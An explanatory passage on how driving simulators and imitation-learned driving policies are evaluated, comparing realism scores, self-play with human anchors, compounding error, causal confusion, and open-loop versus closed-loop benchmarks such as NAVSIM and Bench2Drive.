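- motion: speed, acceleration, rate of turning, and how quickly that rate changes
- interaction: distance to the nearest road user, time to collision, and whether a collision happens
- map: distance to the edge of the road, and whether the road user leaves the road

A 2025 revision added running red lights to the map group.

For each feature, the scoring program sorts the values from the rollouts into bins and finds the bin that contains the recorded value. Suppose a real driver was travelling at 8.3 metres per second, and the bin runs from 8 to 9. If 8 of the 32 simulated speeds at that moment fall in the same bin, the likelihood of the recorded speed is 8/32, or 0.25, before any smoothing. If no simulated speeds fell in the bin, the likelihood would be zero and its logarithm infinite, so every bin needs a small amount added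 to it.

The contest is more lenient about timing than this example. It treats the steps as independent samples and pools a car's speeds from all 80 steps of all 32 rollouts, so a simulated driver doesn't have to brake at the same instant as the real one. The program looks up each recorded step in the pooled distribution and combines the results:

$$m_{i,j}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_{i,j,t}\right),$$

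where $p_{i,j,t}$ is the likelihood of the recorded value of feature $j$ in scene $i$ at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps with a valid recording. This is a geometric mean, and the reciprocal of the perplexity used for chess programs. Three steps with likelihoods of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 give 0.25. The realism score is then a weighted average over the features and the $N$ scenes:

$$\text{realism}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{9}w_j\,m_{i,j},\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{9}w_j=1.$$

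Collisions and leaving the road each have twice the weight of any other feature, so together they make up 4/11 of the total weight. The published formula also divides by the number of features, which is inconsistent with weights that already sum to 1.

Even a perfect copy of the recording scores less than 1. If a car travelled at 8 metres per second for half the scene and 12 for the other half, each speed makes up half of the pooled distribution, so every step scores 0.5. As a check, Montali and colleagues submitted 32 copies of the hidden recordings, which scored 0.722. The best entry in their 2023 results scored 0.645, cars that kept their last speed and direction scored 0.287, and random movement scored 0.155.

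The 0.722 ceiling applies only to that version of the scoring. In *BehaviorGPT*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2024) report winning the 2024 contest with 0.7473, but the higher score doesn't mean that their model was more realistic than real human traffic.

### Why match a distribution instead of a path

An older measure, average displacement error, is the mean distance between a simulated car and the recorded one. It works badly when the recorded driver could reasonably have done something else. Suppose half of all drivers at a fork end up 10 metres to the left and half 10 metres to the right. A simulator that chooses a side at random is right half the time and 20 metres off the other half, for an average error of 10 metres. A simulator that always drives straight into the barrier between the two roads is always 10 metres off, so it has the same average error and a lower average squared error.

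The contest scores the random chooser above the car that hits the barrier. The random chooser gives the recorded side a likelihood of about a half, while the other car gives it almost zero and also loses points for the collision. In the 2023 results, the best entry had a higher average displacement error (3.86 metres) than MTR+++ (2.13 metres), the next-best entry from another team. Montali and colleagues also found that a model scored 11% higher when it produced 32 different rollouts than when it repeated its most likely rollout 32 times.

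Collision counts alone would be no better as a test of realism, because cars that never move rarely hit anything.

Zhou and colleagues describe a similar problem in training. A network that predicts only a tenth of a second ahead can get a low error by copying each car's current state, just as copying the previous frame gets nearly every cell right in a grid game. They therefore trained BehaviorGPT to predict longer stretches of movement, for which copying isn't enough.

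### What the realism score misses

An eight-second simulation is long enough to include a lane change but too short to show whether a car keeps missing its exit or gets stuck behind a delivery truck. Models also only have to simulate the road users who are visible at the start, so the test leaves out a child who steps out from behind a van three seconds later. Montali and colleagues point out, however, that a driving policy should be cautious about places where someone could be hidden from view.

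Scoring the features separately ignores how they relate to each other. A car that waits three seconds at a stop line has the same distribution of speeds as one that waits three seconds in the middle of the block, and its distances to the kerb may be similar too. The recorded driver had a reason to stop at the line, but the speed feature doesn't include it.

Rare events hardly affect the realism score, which is a weighted average. If a simulated car crashes in 1 of its 32 eight-second rollouts and the real car didn't crash, the likelihood for collisions falls from 1 to 31/32. Collisions have a weight of 2/11, so the realism score drops by less than 0.006. A person who crashed that often would have an accident about every four minutes.

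Several teams removed rollouts that contained collisions, which raised their scores because the recordings of human traffic contain so few. But real drivers get distracted, and simulated traffic in which nobody makes a mistake is an easy test for a self-driving car. Removing these rollouts can also hide collisions that the self-driving car caused.

The contest also provides little evidence about how simulated traffic would react to an unfamiliar car, because each team supplied the policy for the self-driving car as well as the traffic around it. Frequent replanning could also lower a score. One model by Montali and colleagues scored 0.338 when it replanned every tenth of a second and 0.575 when it replanned every half-second, although it then couldn't respond to anything between plans. It scored worse with frequent replanning because it had never learned to recover from its own errors.

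### Half an hour of human driving

A realistic simulated driver could still drive poorly. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, June 2026) measured both realism and driving success for the same policies.

SMART, an imitation-learning model, chooses each road user's next short movement from a fixed list, much as a language model chooses the next word. The strongest version learned from all 500,000 of Waymo's training scenes, about 52 days of driving. In further training, it drove from its own output but was kept close to the recordings.

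In the self-play simulator, each road user's destination was the end point of its recorded trip. It gained 1 point for getting within two metres of that point and lost 1 point for colliding or leaving the road. Nothing else affected the score. Training ran for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of simulated driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

A policy trained this way has no reason to drive like a person. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore gave some policies an anchor, a network trained by behavioural cloning on a small amount of human driving. The smallest successful amount was 200 scenes of nine seconds, or 30 minutes. All of it came from expert drivers at the wheel of Waymo's own vehicles, so the anchor learned from better driving than the average motorist's. The full training loss is

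$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\rho_{\pi_\theta}}\left[\sum_a \tau(a\mid o)\ln\frac{\tau(a\mid o)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid o)}\right].$$

The first term is the loss from PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and trains the policy to reach its goal. In the second, $\tau(a\mid o)$ is the probability that the anchor takes action $a$ after observing $o$, and $\pi_\theta(a\mid o)$ is the policy's probability of taking the same action. The average is over situations $o$ that the policy meets in its own driving, and $\lambda$, set at 0.075, is the weight of the anchor term.

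Suppose the anchor waits for a gap 80% of the time and goes the other 20%. If the policy waits 60% of the time, the sum is 0.09. If it waits 10% of the time, the sum is 1.36, about 15 times larger. The penalty grows without limit as the policy stops doing something the anchor often does. Kieto's battle-game policy had the same kind of penalty, but its anchor was an earlier version of the policy rather than a copy of human play.

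On its own, the anchor completed only 37% of its trips among recorded traffic, compared with about 97% for the policy trained with its help. The policy therefore learned to reach its destinations mostly through self-play, while the anchor influenced how it drove.

| Policy | Human driving copied | Realism score | Trips completed safely | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
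| SMART | 52 days | 0.755 | 65.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Self-play alone | None | 0.680 | 96.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.725 | 96.8% | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The last three columns give results for a single car driving among replayed recordings in 10,000 scenes that the policies had not trained on. A trip counts as completed safely if the car reaches its goal without colliding or leaving the road. The completion figures can't come from the test in which each policy controlled all the traffic, because SMART left the road 53.5% of the time there and could have safely completed at most 46.5% of its trips.

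SMART is the most realistic but doesn't have the fewest collisions. Self-play alone is the least realistic but almost always reaches its destination. Realism and safety don't simply trade off, since SMART also causes fewer collisions than self-play alone.

Much of the unrealistic behaviour of the policy trained by self-play alone is haste. It finished its trips in 3.8 seconds on average, while the anchored policy took 6.4. The training method discounts later rewards by 1% per tenth-of-a-second step, so arriving after 38 steps is worth 0.68 points and arriving after 64 is worth 0.53. People seldom drive as though every tenth of a second mattered. The anchored policy also kept longer following distances and gave way more at junctions.

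With the anchor, completed trips rose by only 0.1 percentage points, because the car collided less but left the road more often. The improvement is clearer in how severe the collisions were. In a separate analysis, a policy trained by self-play alone caused 213 at-fault collisions, of which about 50 changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour. An anchored policy caused 62, of which only about one was that severe. The completion rate alone does not reflect this gain, because a severe crash and a wheel over the kerb each count as one failed trip.

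The anchored policy also used recorded data beyond its 30 minutes of demonstrations. Its maps, starting positions and destinations came from up to 50,000 scenes, totalling 125 hours. When it had the same anchor but practised in only 10 scenes, its at-fault collision rate was 14%. Cornelisse and colleagues showed that a policy needs to copy very little human driving if it can practise in many recorded places, which is useful because maps and positions are much cheaper to collect than demonstrations.

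### Did SMART know where to go?

The self-play policies received the destination as an input. Cornelisse and colleagues describe no such input for SMART, which continues the traffic plausibly. SMART failed the task if it turned right when the recorded driver turned left, even if it did so without incident.

SMART was not given the destination, which probably explains most of its low completion rate. It failed 34.6% of its trips, but it collided in 4.4% and left the road in 1.1%. So at least 29% of its trips had no accident but ended somewhere other than the recorded destination. The gap between completion rates of 65% and 97% is therefore poor evidence that SMART drives worse. A fair comparison would give SMART the destination too, or count any safe and legal route as a success.

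The missing goal also affects the realism scores, but in the other direction, because knowing where the recorded driver ended up makes it easier to produce a similar trip. If the self-play policies had this information when Cornelisse and colleagues scored their realism, SMART's lead is more impressive than it looks.

Collisions are a better basis for comparison, since hitting another car is bad whatever the destination. But the policies may not have spent equal time on the road, because cars seem to leave the simulation when they reach their goal. If SMART drove for the full eight seconds, its at-fault collision rate was about 0.20% per second, against 0.11% for the anchored policy. The anchored policy still does better, but by a smaller factor than before adjusting for driving time.

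### Why SMART left the road so often

When SMART controlled all the traffic, 53.5% of its road users left the road, compared with 1.1% when it drove one car among recorded traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Bad driving probably doesn't explain most of the off-road rate in the tests with all traffic. Versions of SMART trained on 10 minutes of recordings left the road in 18.6% of single-car tests, and more training clearly lowered that rate. In the tests with all traffic, 7,000 times as much training data only lowered the rate from 55.8% to 53.5%, so something other than driving skill probably affects it. The count may, for example, include parked cars or pedestrians who were already over the road's edge when the scene began.

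Another team's results support this doubt. In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested SMART with the same kind of further training. Under the contest's rules, 12.5% of road users left the road, but the rate was 2.5% when the team counted only moving ones. The 53.5% figure therefore shouldn't count as evidence that a realistic model can't stay on the road. In the single-car test, SMART left the road slightly less often than the anchored policy.

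### Traffic that cannot react

Replayed cars follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. If the tested car stops where the recorded driver kept going, the car behind may hit it. To allow for this, Cornelisse and colleagues blamed the tested car for a collision only if it was moving towards the other vehicle and that vehicle was in front of it.

The rule removes many collisions that would be unfair to count against a car, but also some that should count. Under the rule, a car isn't at fault if it brakes for no reason and gets hit from behind, or if it cuts in so sharply that the driver behind can't stop. But it can be at fault when a replayed vehicle swerves in front of it and leaves no time to brake.

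Replayed traffic also favours policies that drive like the recorded person. The recorded drivers left gaps for the car that was there at the time. If a policy arrives early, the gap is somewhere else and the replayed cars don't adjust. The policy trained by self-play alone was on average 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the recorded car, compared with 5.6 metres for the anchored policy. Some of the extra collisions under self-play alone may therefore come from unusual timing that real drivers might have accommodated.

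Cornelisse and colleagues selected the 200 scenes in which the tested car's path crossed the most other paths, and ran them with both replayed traffic and cars that follow a simple rule to keep their distance from the car ahead.

| Policy, in the 200 hardest scenes | At-fault collisions, replayed traffic | At-fault collisions, reacting traffic | Trips completed safely, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
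| Self-play alone | 4.9% | 3.8% | 89.3% |
| Self-play with 30-minute anchor | 2.6% | 2.8% | 89.0% |
| SMART | 2.7% | Not tested | Not tested |

When the other cars could react, the anchored policy's advantage over self-play alone fell from 2.3 percentage points to 1.0, and the remaining advantage could be partly due to chance. This suggests replayed traffic exaggerates the benefit of the anchor. But rule-following cars accommodate other drivers more than people do, so the benefit among human drivers could be larger than 1.0 point.

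SMART's result matters more for the separation between realism and safety. Over all 10,000 scenes, the anchored policy had fewer than half as many at-fault collisions as SMART, but in these 200 hard scenes the rates were practically the same. Among replayed traffic, the 30-minute policy's lead over SMART grew from about 31 percentage points to about 50 in completed trips but almost disappeared in at-fault collisions. These figures don't support the statement by Cornelisse and colleagues that their anchored policies keep their lead by the same margins in the hard scenes.

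A policy can also learn to exploit traffic that never reacts. Policies trained among replayed cars had at-fault collision rates of 0.2% to 0.3% in that traffic, lower than any policy in the main comparison. But when driving among copies of themselves, they did worse than policies trained by self-play. A low collision rate among replayed cars may therefore show only that a policy has learned to drive around cars that don't react to it.

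A better test would give all the policies the same destination and use simulated drivers that react as people do and are trained separately from every policy under test. The results would still depend on how good those simulated drivers are, but the test wouldn't count every departure from the recording as a mistake.

### Counting abnormal events

Wang, Xiang and colleagues studied the problem in simulated traffic. Waymo's recordings come from sensors on one car, which can't detect everything that other drivers see. A driver ahead may brake for an obstacle hidden from the recording car. A model trained on that recording, which doesn't show the obstacle, can learn to stop for no reason.

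The researchers used an existing simulator, CAT-K (SMART with the further training described earlier), to continue each of 15,000 recorded scenes 32 times. A program then labelled each road user's behaviour at each step as normal or abnormal. The abnormal behaviours were collisions, unexplained stops, traffic-light violations, leaving the road, driving the wrong way, and jerking back and forth. About 13% of the steps were abnormal.

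They used these labels to train a second network to rate possible movements from 0 to 1. Their system, CRAFT, leaves the simulator's weights unchanged. At each step, it multiplies the simulator's probability for each movement by $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the movement's rating, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The probability of a movement rated 1 therefore rises about 7.4-fold relative to that of a movement rated 0.

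| Traffic | Realism score | Scenes with a collision | Scenes with someone off the road | Scenes with a traffic-light violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | Not given | 5.2% | 14.4% | 20.7% |
| CAT-K | 0.765 | 15.7% | 19.5% | 36.5% |
| CAT-K with CRAFT | 0.719 | 10.8% | 16.6% | 26.6% |

The event rates cover all moving road users, so a scene counts if any one of them misbehaves. The traffic-light column also includes drivers who fail to move off on green. The row for recorded traffic shows collisions in about one of every 20 nine-second scenes. Real drivers collide much less often than that, so many of these collisions must be false alarms from boxes that overlap because of measurement errors. If false alarms are equally common in simulated traffic, subtracting the recorded rate leaves CAT-K with 10.5 percentage points of extra collisions and CRAFT with 5.6, so CRAFT removes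 nearly half of the excess.

Applying the labelling rules directly during simulation hardly helped, with collisions in 15.5% of scenes. Such rules usually detect a problem only once it has happened. The trained network gave a low rating at least a second before almost half of the abnormal events, early enough to choose another movement. CRAFT has an advantage in this test because the researchers trained it to avoid much the same events that they counted.

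CRAFT made the simulated traffic safer but lowered its realism score. Wang, Xiang and colleagues argue that the contest's score favours imitation of incomplete recordings. In their example, a recorded car slows down and disappears from the sensors' view after about four seconds. CAT-K's version slows down and stops in the middle of an empty road, while CRAFT's keeps going. CAT-K scores 0.612 for this scene and CRAFT 0.510.

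The example shows that pointless behaviour can get the better score, but it probably doesn't explain the whole fall in CRAFT's score. CRAFT's rollouts also seem to have become too alike. Its average rollout was 3.5 metres from the recorded movement and the closest of the 32 was 3.3 metres away, compared with 3.9 and 2.0 metres for CAT-K. Since CRAFT's closest rollout was hardly closer than its average one, its rollouts must differ very little. Someone testing a self-driving car needs traffic that can behave in several ways, so part of CRAFT's lower score reflects a real weakness.

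### Driving in an unfamiliar city

The studies discussed so far used Waymo's recordings, most of which involve little interaction between cars. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) measured success and realism on another dataset, nuPlan. They took a policy that had learned to imitate drivers in Boston and moved it to Singapore, where people drive on the left.

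The Boston imitator reached its goal in only 42% of Singapore trips, and its realism score was 0.680. The researchers then trained it by self-play on Singapore's maps, keeping it close to its original version and using no recordings of Singapore drivers. Policies from different stages of this training reached their goals 87% to 94% of the time, with realism scores between 0.757 and 0.770. A policy that had imitated eight hours of Singapore driving reached its goal 55% of the time, with a realism score of 0.701.

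So practice made the driving both more successful and more realistic, because a car that keeps leaving the road doesn't drive like a human or reach its destination. For an imitator this weak, a low realism score does indicate a lack of ability, but SMART was already good enough that a further gain in realism does not necessarily mean better driving.

Self-play without a human anchor reached nearly every goal in Singapore, but its realism stopped improving at a lower level. Among the anchored policies, the most successful completed 7 percentage points more trips and scored only 0.012 lower on realism.

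The human success rate of 88% comes from recorded trips that the researchers converted into the limited set of movements available to the policies. The people had actually reached the places where their recordings ended, so the conversion caused the failures. A policy that succeeds 94% of the time has therefore learned to work well within the simulator's restrictions, but this doesn't show that it drives better than people in Singapore.

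## Testing whether a policy that matches human driving can control the car

The imitation policy trained in Boston did badly in Singapore because the streets were unfamiliar. Even on familiar streets, a small drift towards the kerb can put the car in an unfamiliar situation, where the policy is more likely to make another mistake. Researchers call this compounding error, and open-loop tests can't reveal it.

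### How fast mistakes can build up

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let $\epsilon$ be the policy's chance of choosing a different action from the human's, averaged over the situations that the human met. A drive lasts $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1 depending on how badly it goes. The expected total cost $J$ then satisfies

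$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy trained by behavioural cloning and $\pi^*$ is the human. Take $\epsilon=0.001$ and $T=90$, or nine seconds at ten decisions a second. An open-loop test would find an average of 0.09 mistakes per drive. When the policy controls the car, the bound allows an extra cost of up to 8.1, as much as 8.1 completely bad steps.

That is a worst case, which arises only when the mistakes come at the start and the car can't recover. Suppose a policy errs on the first step in 9% of drives and makes no other mistakes in the situations that the human met. Its average error over the 90 steps is still 0.001. If the first mistake puts the car where every later action is also wrong, the policy gets all 90 steps wrong in 9% of drives, an average of 8.1 wrong steps per drive. If the risk of a first mistake is the same at every step, the average is about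 4. On most roads it is lower still, because a car that drifts a little can usually get back on course.

The limit is lower if someone corrects the policy in the situations it reaches by itself. Ross and colleagues show that

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the policy's own situations, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. If the expert can put any mistake right at a cost of 1, the extra cost in the example is at most 0.09. Doubling the length of the drive doubles this limit but quadruples the earlier one. However, $u$ can be as large as $T$ when a mistake is irreversible, such as driving off a bridge, and then correction guarantees no improvement.

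Their training method, DAgger, lets the policy drive and asks the expert what they would have done in each situation it reached. The researchers add the answers to the training data, train again and repeat. DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering in a racing game and playing *Super Mario Bros.* But an error rate of 0.001 is harder to achieve across the wider set of situations DAgger collects, so the two limits aren't quite directly comparable.

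### When more information makes driving worse

Drift is a separate fault from causal confusion, because a policy can drift even if it brakes in response to the right cues. In causal confusion, a model relies on a shortcut, as de Haan's hypothetical car does with the dashboard light and GameNGen does when shooting makes an enemy appear.

De Haan and colleagues trained networks to copy expert play in simple games, and in some versions they printed the player's previous action on the screen as a number. In *Pong*, the network trained with this number predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but scored fewer points when it played.

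They found the same pattern in another team's driving results from the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that received the car's past path had a lower error on held-out recordings than one that didn't (0.834 against 0.989). But when the networks drove, the one that received the past path covered little more than half the distance, needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions. People usually keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so a network can predict a recording well by repeating the last action. If it also repeats its own last action when driving, the car may never start to brake. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) calls this the latching problem.

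A tester can expose the confusion with an intervention, which means changing the suspected cue while keeping the road scene the same. For the hypothetical car, there are four cases:

| Road | Dashboard light | Policy that responds to pedestrians | Policy that responds to the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian ahead | On | Brakes | Brakes |
| Pedestrian ahead | Off | Brakes | Keeps going |
| Clear | On | Keeps going | Brakes |
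| Clear | Off | Keeps going | Keeps going |

The recordings almost always show the situations in the first and last rows, where the policies agree. A pedestrian appears with the light off only in the moment before the driver's foot reaches the pedal. The tester can produce the middle rows by editing the light in or out of the image, and one such pair is enough to tell the policies apart.

De Haan and colleagues used interventions to repair policies as well as diagnose them. They trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then looked for the right subset by asking an expert about selected situations or by letting the network drive with different subsets and comparing the rewards. With either method, interventions can rule out only the cues that someone has thought to change.

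### Planners that hardly needed to look

In 2023, researchers commonly tested camera-based planners on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 driving scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore. A planner predicted where the car would go over the next three seconds, and its main score was the average distance between the predicted and recorded paths, known as L2 error. Two prominent planners, UniAD and VAD, were end-to-end networks, in which a single trained system turns sensor data into a planned path.

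In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested a small planning network that used no camera images and that they called an impractical toy. Its input was 21 numbers representing the car's recent path, speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for the better version of VAD. The command revealed part of the answer because the researchers, following common practice, derived it from where the recorded car went next. Without the command, the error was 0.35 metres, still below VAD's.

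In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues removed the past path as well, in case it leaked information, and added a measure of how often planned paths hit the edge of the road.

| Planner | Average error | Planned paths that hit the kerb |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on at the current speed, straight ahead | 0.83 m | 8.62% |
| Small network with the car's motion and a command, no cameras | 0.35 m | 2.93% |
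| UniAD, without the car's motion data | 1.03 m | 1.93% |
| UniAD, with the car's motion data | 0.46 m | 1.59% |
| VAD, without the car's motion data | 1.25 m | 3.82% |
| VAD, with the car's motion data | 0.37 m | 2.47% |

A rule of always driving straight had a lower average error than both camera systems when they had no motion data. This is less surprising given that 73.9% of the nuScenes data is straight driving. The ranking reverses on the kerb measure, because the rule drives off the road at every bend and the small network leaves the road more often than UniAD. The cameras were therefore useful, but the usual score reflected little of what they added.

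Li and colleagues then replaced all of VAD's camera images with blank ones. VAD could no longer detect anything, but its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they kept the real images but gave VAD half the car's real speed as input, the error rose to 3.19 metres.

A car's position in three seconds depends on its speed, so VAD's sensitivity to speed isn't a fault by itself. The result with blank images is more worrying, but blanking the images also raised kerb hits by half, to 3.71%, so VAD had been using information from its cameras that the average error mostly didn't reflect. Blank images are also unlike anything in the training data, and VAD may fall back on speed only when the images are blank. Removing one pedestrian from an otherwise normal image would be a better test of whether VAD brakes for pedestrians.

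### Letting the plan have consequences

Newer benchmarks score a plan by what happens when the car follows it. NuPlan uses recorded scenes, but the planner controls the car. It tests planning only, so the planner receives the positions of other road users instead of camera images. In its 2023 contest, the top entry on the open-loop test performed poorly on the closed-loop test.

NAVSIM uses real sensor recordings and goes only part of the way. The policy plans once, and the program moves the car along that plan for four seconds among replayed traffic. A study by Bosch researchers, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, gives the original score as

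$$\text{PDMS}=NC\times DAC\times\frac{5\,TTC+2\,C+5\,EP}{12}.$$

$NC$ falls if the car causes a collision, and $DAC$ falls if it leaves the road. The rest of the score is a weighted average of time to collision, comfort and progress along the route. A safe, comfortable plan that makes 80% of the possible progress scores about 0.92, and one that drives into another car can score zero however closely it matches the recording. But the policy never has to deal with the results of its plan. A second version also restarts the policy from disturbed positions to test whether it can recover, though it still plans only once per start.

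Bench2Drive is a fully closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator. The policy drives 220 routes, each about 150 metres long and containing one difficulty, such as a cut-in or an emergency stop, and the simulated traffic reacts to it. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by 0.5 for each pedestrian hit, 0.6 for each vehicle hit and 0.7 for each red light run. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores $100\times0.6\times0.7=42$.

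### Whether the rankings agree

Wang and colleagues compared published results to see whether systems that do well in open loop also do well in closed loop. Across seven systems, open-loop L2 error was almost no help in predicting the closed-loop driving score. UniAD had the lowest error but the second-lowest driving score. The researchers report a rank correlation of −0.36 between the two measures, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with better driving. The values in their table give −0.14, but with seven systems neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero.

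NAVSIM's score matched Bench2Drive's driving score much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. The clearest exception is SafeDrive, which had the best collision and road-keeping results on NAVSIM but ranked third overall on it and fifth on Bench2Drive.

Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's lower score to its caution, because Bench2Drive penalises slow driving. But they also say that the scoring version used in this comparison leaves slow driving out of the driving score and gives extra time to finish. The penalty therefore can't explain the gap, although a cautious car could still get stuck. Chance may explain part of it, since the same system's score can vary by about 5 points between runs and SafeDrive was only 7 points behind the next system.

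The eight systems also differ in their cameras, networks and training data, and newer systems tend to do better at everything, which makes any two rankings more alike. So 0.90 is encouraging, but NAVSIM is probably better at separating a weak system from a strong one than at ordering two good ones. Wang and colleagues also cite research at Waymo that found that, within one family of networks, lower open-loop error consistently went with fewer closed-loop failures. Engineers therefore have more reason to trust an open-loop score when they enlarge a network than when they choose between different designs.

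Open-loop tests are also more informative on harder scenes. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five systems in both open and closed loop on scenes with more varied driving than nuScenes. The small network without camera input, which had matched the leaders on nuScenes, came last on both tests. The top system still differed between the two, with VAD having the lowest open-loop error and UniAD the best closed-loop driving.

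### When the test does some of the driving

The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that closed-loop scores depend on details that open-loop tests don't have, such as the controller that turns a planned path into steering. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that the controller can determine the result on Bench2Drive.

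The benchmark's default controller calculates one steering angle from the policy's plan and another that points towards the next target on the route. It often uses the second angle, in some scenarios for more than half of all frames. The designers meant this to steady the car on straight roads, but it also corrects the car's course when the policy drifts, so it hides the compounding error that closed-loop tests are meant to detect.

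The researchers switched this off and tested UniAD and VAD again on ten routes. They also tested a car that does not use its sensors, drives at a constant 5 metres per second and steers towards the target.

| Driver | Driving score, default controller | Driving score, policy steers for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed, no sensors | 48.57 | Not applicable |
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 |

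Under the default controller, UniAD and VAD look equal and not much better than a car that can't see, but VAD is far ahead once they steer for themselves. UniAD also scored low partly because the benchmark placed the route targets much further away than in the training data. Correcting this raised UniAD's score to 26.06 and VAD's to 59.32. With only ten routes, each one changes the success rate by 10 percentage points, but a fall from 53 to 20 is too large to dismiss.

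Bench2Drive's comfort score was also flawed. It divided each drive into one-second segments and counted how many were smooth, so a car that got stuck kept adding smooth segments while it stood still. Across eight systems, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with time spent stationary.

### Legal turns on an impossible map

Driving also requires knowing where the road leads. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on turn-by-turn directions based on New York taxi trips. Given a start, a destination and the turns so far, each transformer predicted the next turn. The predicted turns were nearly always legal, which would normally suggest that the transformers had learned the street map.

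The researchers checked this by comparing routes. If two routes end at the same junction, the same turns should be possible afterwards. If they end at different junctions, some sequence of turns should be possible from only one of them. The networks trained on efficient routes often failed both checks. The map the researchers drew to best fit a network's output contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets.

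The faulty map made the network unreliable when it had to take a detour. When the researchers forced a different legal turn 1% of the time, the share of valid routes to the destination fell from nearly all to about two-thirds. The network had learned to continue the sort of route it had seen, and a detour took it off those routes, much as drifting takes an imitation-trained car away from the middle of the lane. A network trained on random wandering through the same streets handled detours far better, although wandering is a worse example of how to drive a taxi.

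A follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), examined what such networks learn from their training. A transformer trained on simulated orbits predicted planets' positions accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity, and the formula that best described them changed between sets of examples. In the board game Othello, a similar network tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. This may explain the taxi result too, since a network can predict legal turns without tracking exactly which junction the route has reached.

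The network trained on random routes did much better with the same method, so the choice of training examples matters a great deal. These experiments therefore don't show that every sequence predictor lacks a map.

### What reduces these failures

Researchers have tried several ways to improve imitation, the simplest being more data. In tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, SMART's at-fault collision rate fell from 25.0% with ten minutes of recordings to 3.3% with 30 hours and 1.6% with 52 days, although anchored self-play had a lower rate with far less human driving data. But more recordings of the same kind do little about a misleading cue, because they contain it too.

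Better demonstrations can help more. Researchers using CARLA often train a camera-based policy to copy a driving program that has perfect knowledge of the simulated world. The program may brake for a pedestrian the policy can't see behind a van, so the policy learns to brake for no visible reason or in response to the wrong thing. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) rewrote the program to ignore what the policy's sensors couldn't detect and to leave wider margins. The rewritten program drove no better, but the score of the policy that copied it rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on routes of about two kilometres and from 83.6 to 84.9 on Bench2Drive.

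Nguyen and colleagues also found a shortcut like the dashboard light. Their policy steered towards the next target point on the route, sometimes into an adjacent lane that wasn't clear. They gave it three target points instead of one and changed how the network used them, which raised the scores to 42.1 and 89.3. But the car now strayed from its route more often, because steering towards the next target point had also brought it back after mistakes, and the policy hadn't learned to recover without that shortcut.

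Other systems learn from consequences instead of only copying. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) added components to UniAD and VAD that rate possible speeds by the risk of a collision or of breaking a traffic rule. UniAD's results rose by 46.7 points on emergency braking and from 14.2 to 55.3 on traffic signs. These gains came where the new components apply, which is good evidence that the components caused them. But the components deal with speed, so some of UniAD's score may still come from a controller that helps it steer. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that open-loop scores are an especially poor guide for training by trial and reward because they can't measure recovery.

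The evidence that explicit reasoning helps is weaker. SimLingo, which uses a language model to produce written reasoning as it drives, scored 86.0 on Bench2Drive in the results Wang and colleagues compiled, about twice VAD's score. But SparseDriveV2, which chooses from a fixed list of possible paths, scored 89.2. The systems differ in too many ways to show what the reasoning contributed. A fairer test would train the same network with and without reasoning and compare how each version handles unfamiliar situations.

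### How much of the gap remains

Nguyen and colleagues' policy, trained on a larger and more varied dataset, reached 95 out of 100 on Bench2Drive and more than doubled the previous best on the two-kilometre routes. A policy trained by imitation can now control the car well on short simulated routes. But this policy imitated a computer program, so its success isn't evidence that matching human drivers is enough for good control.

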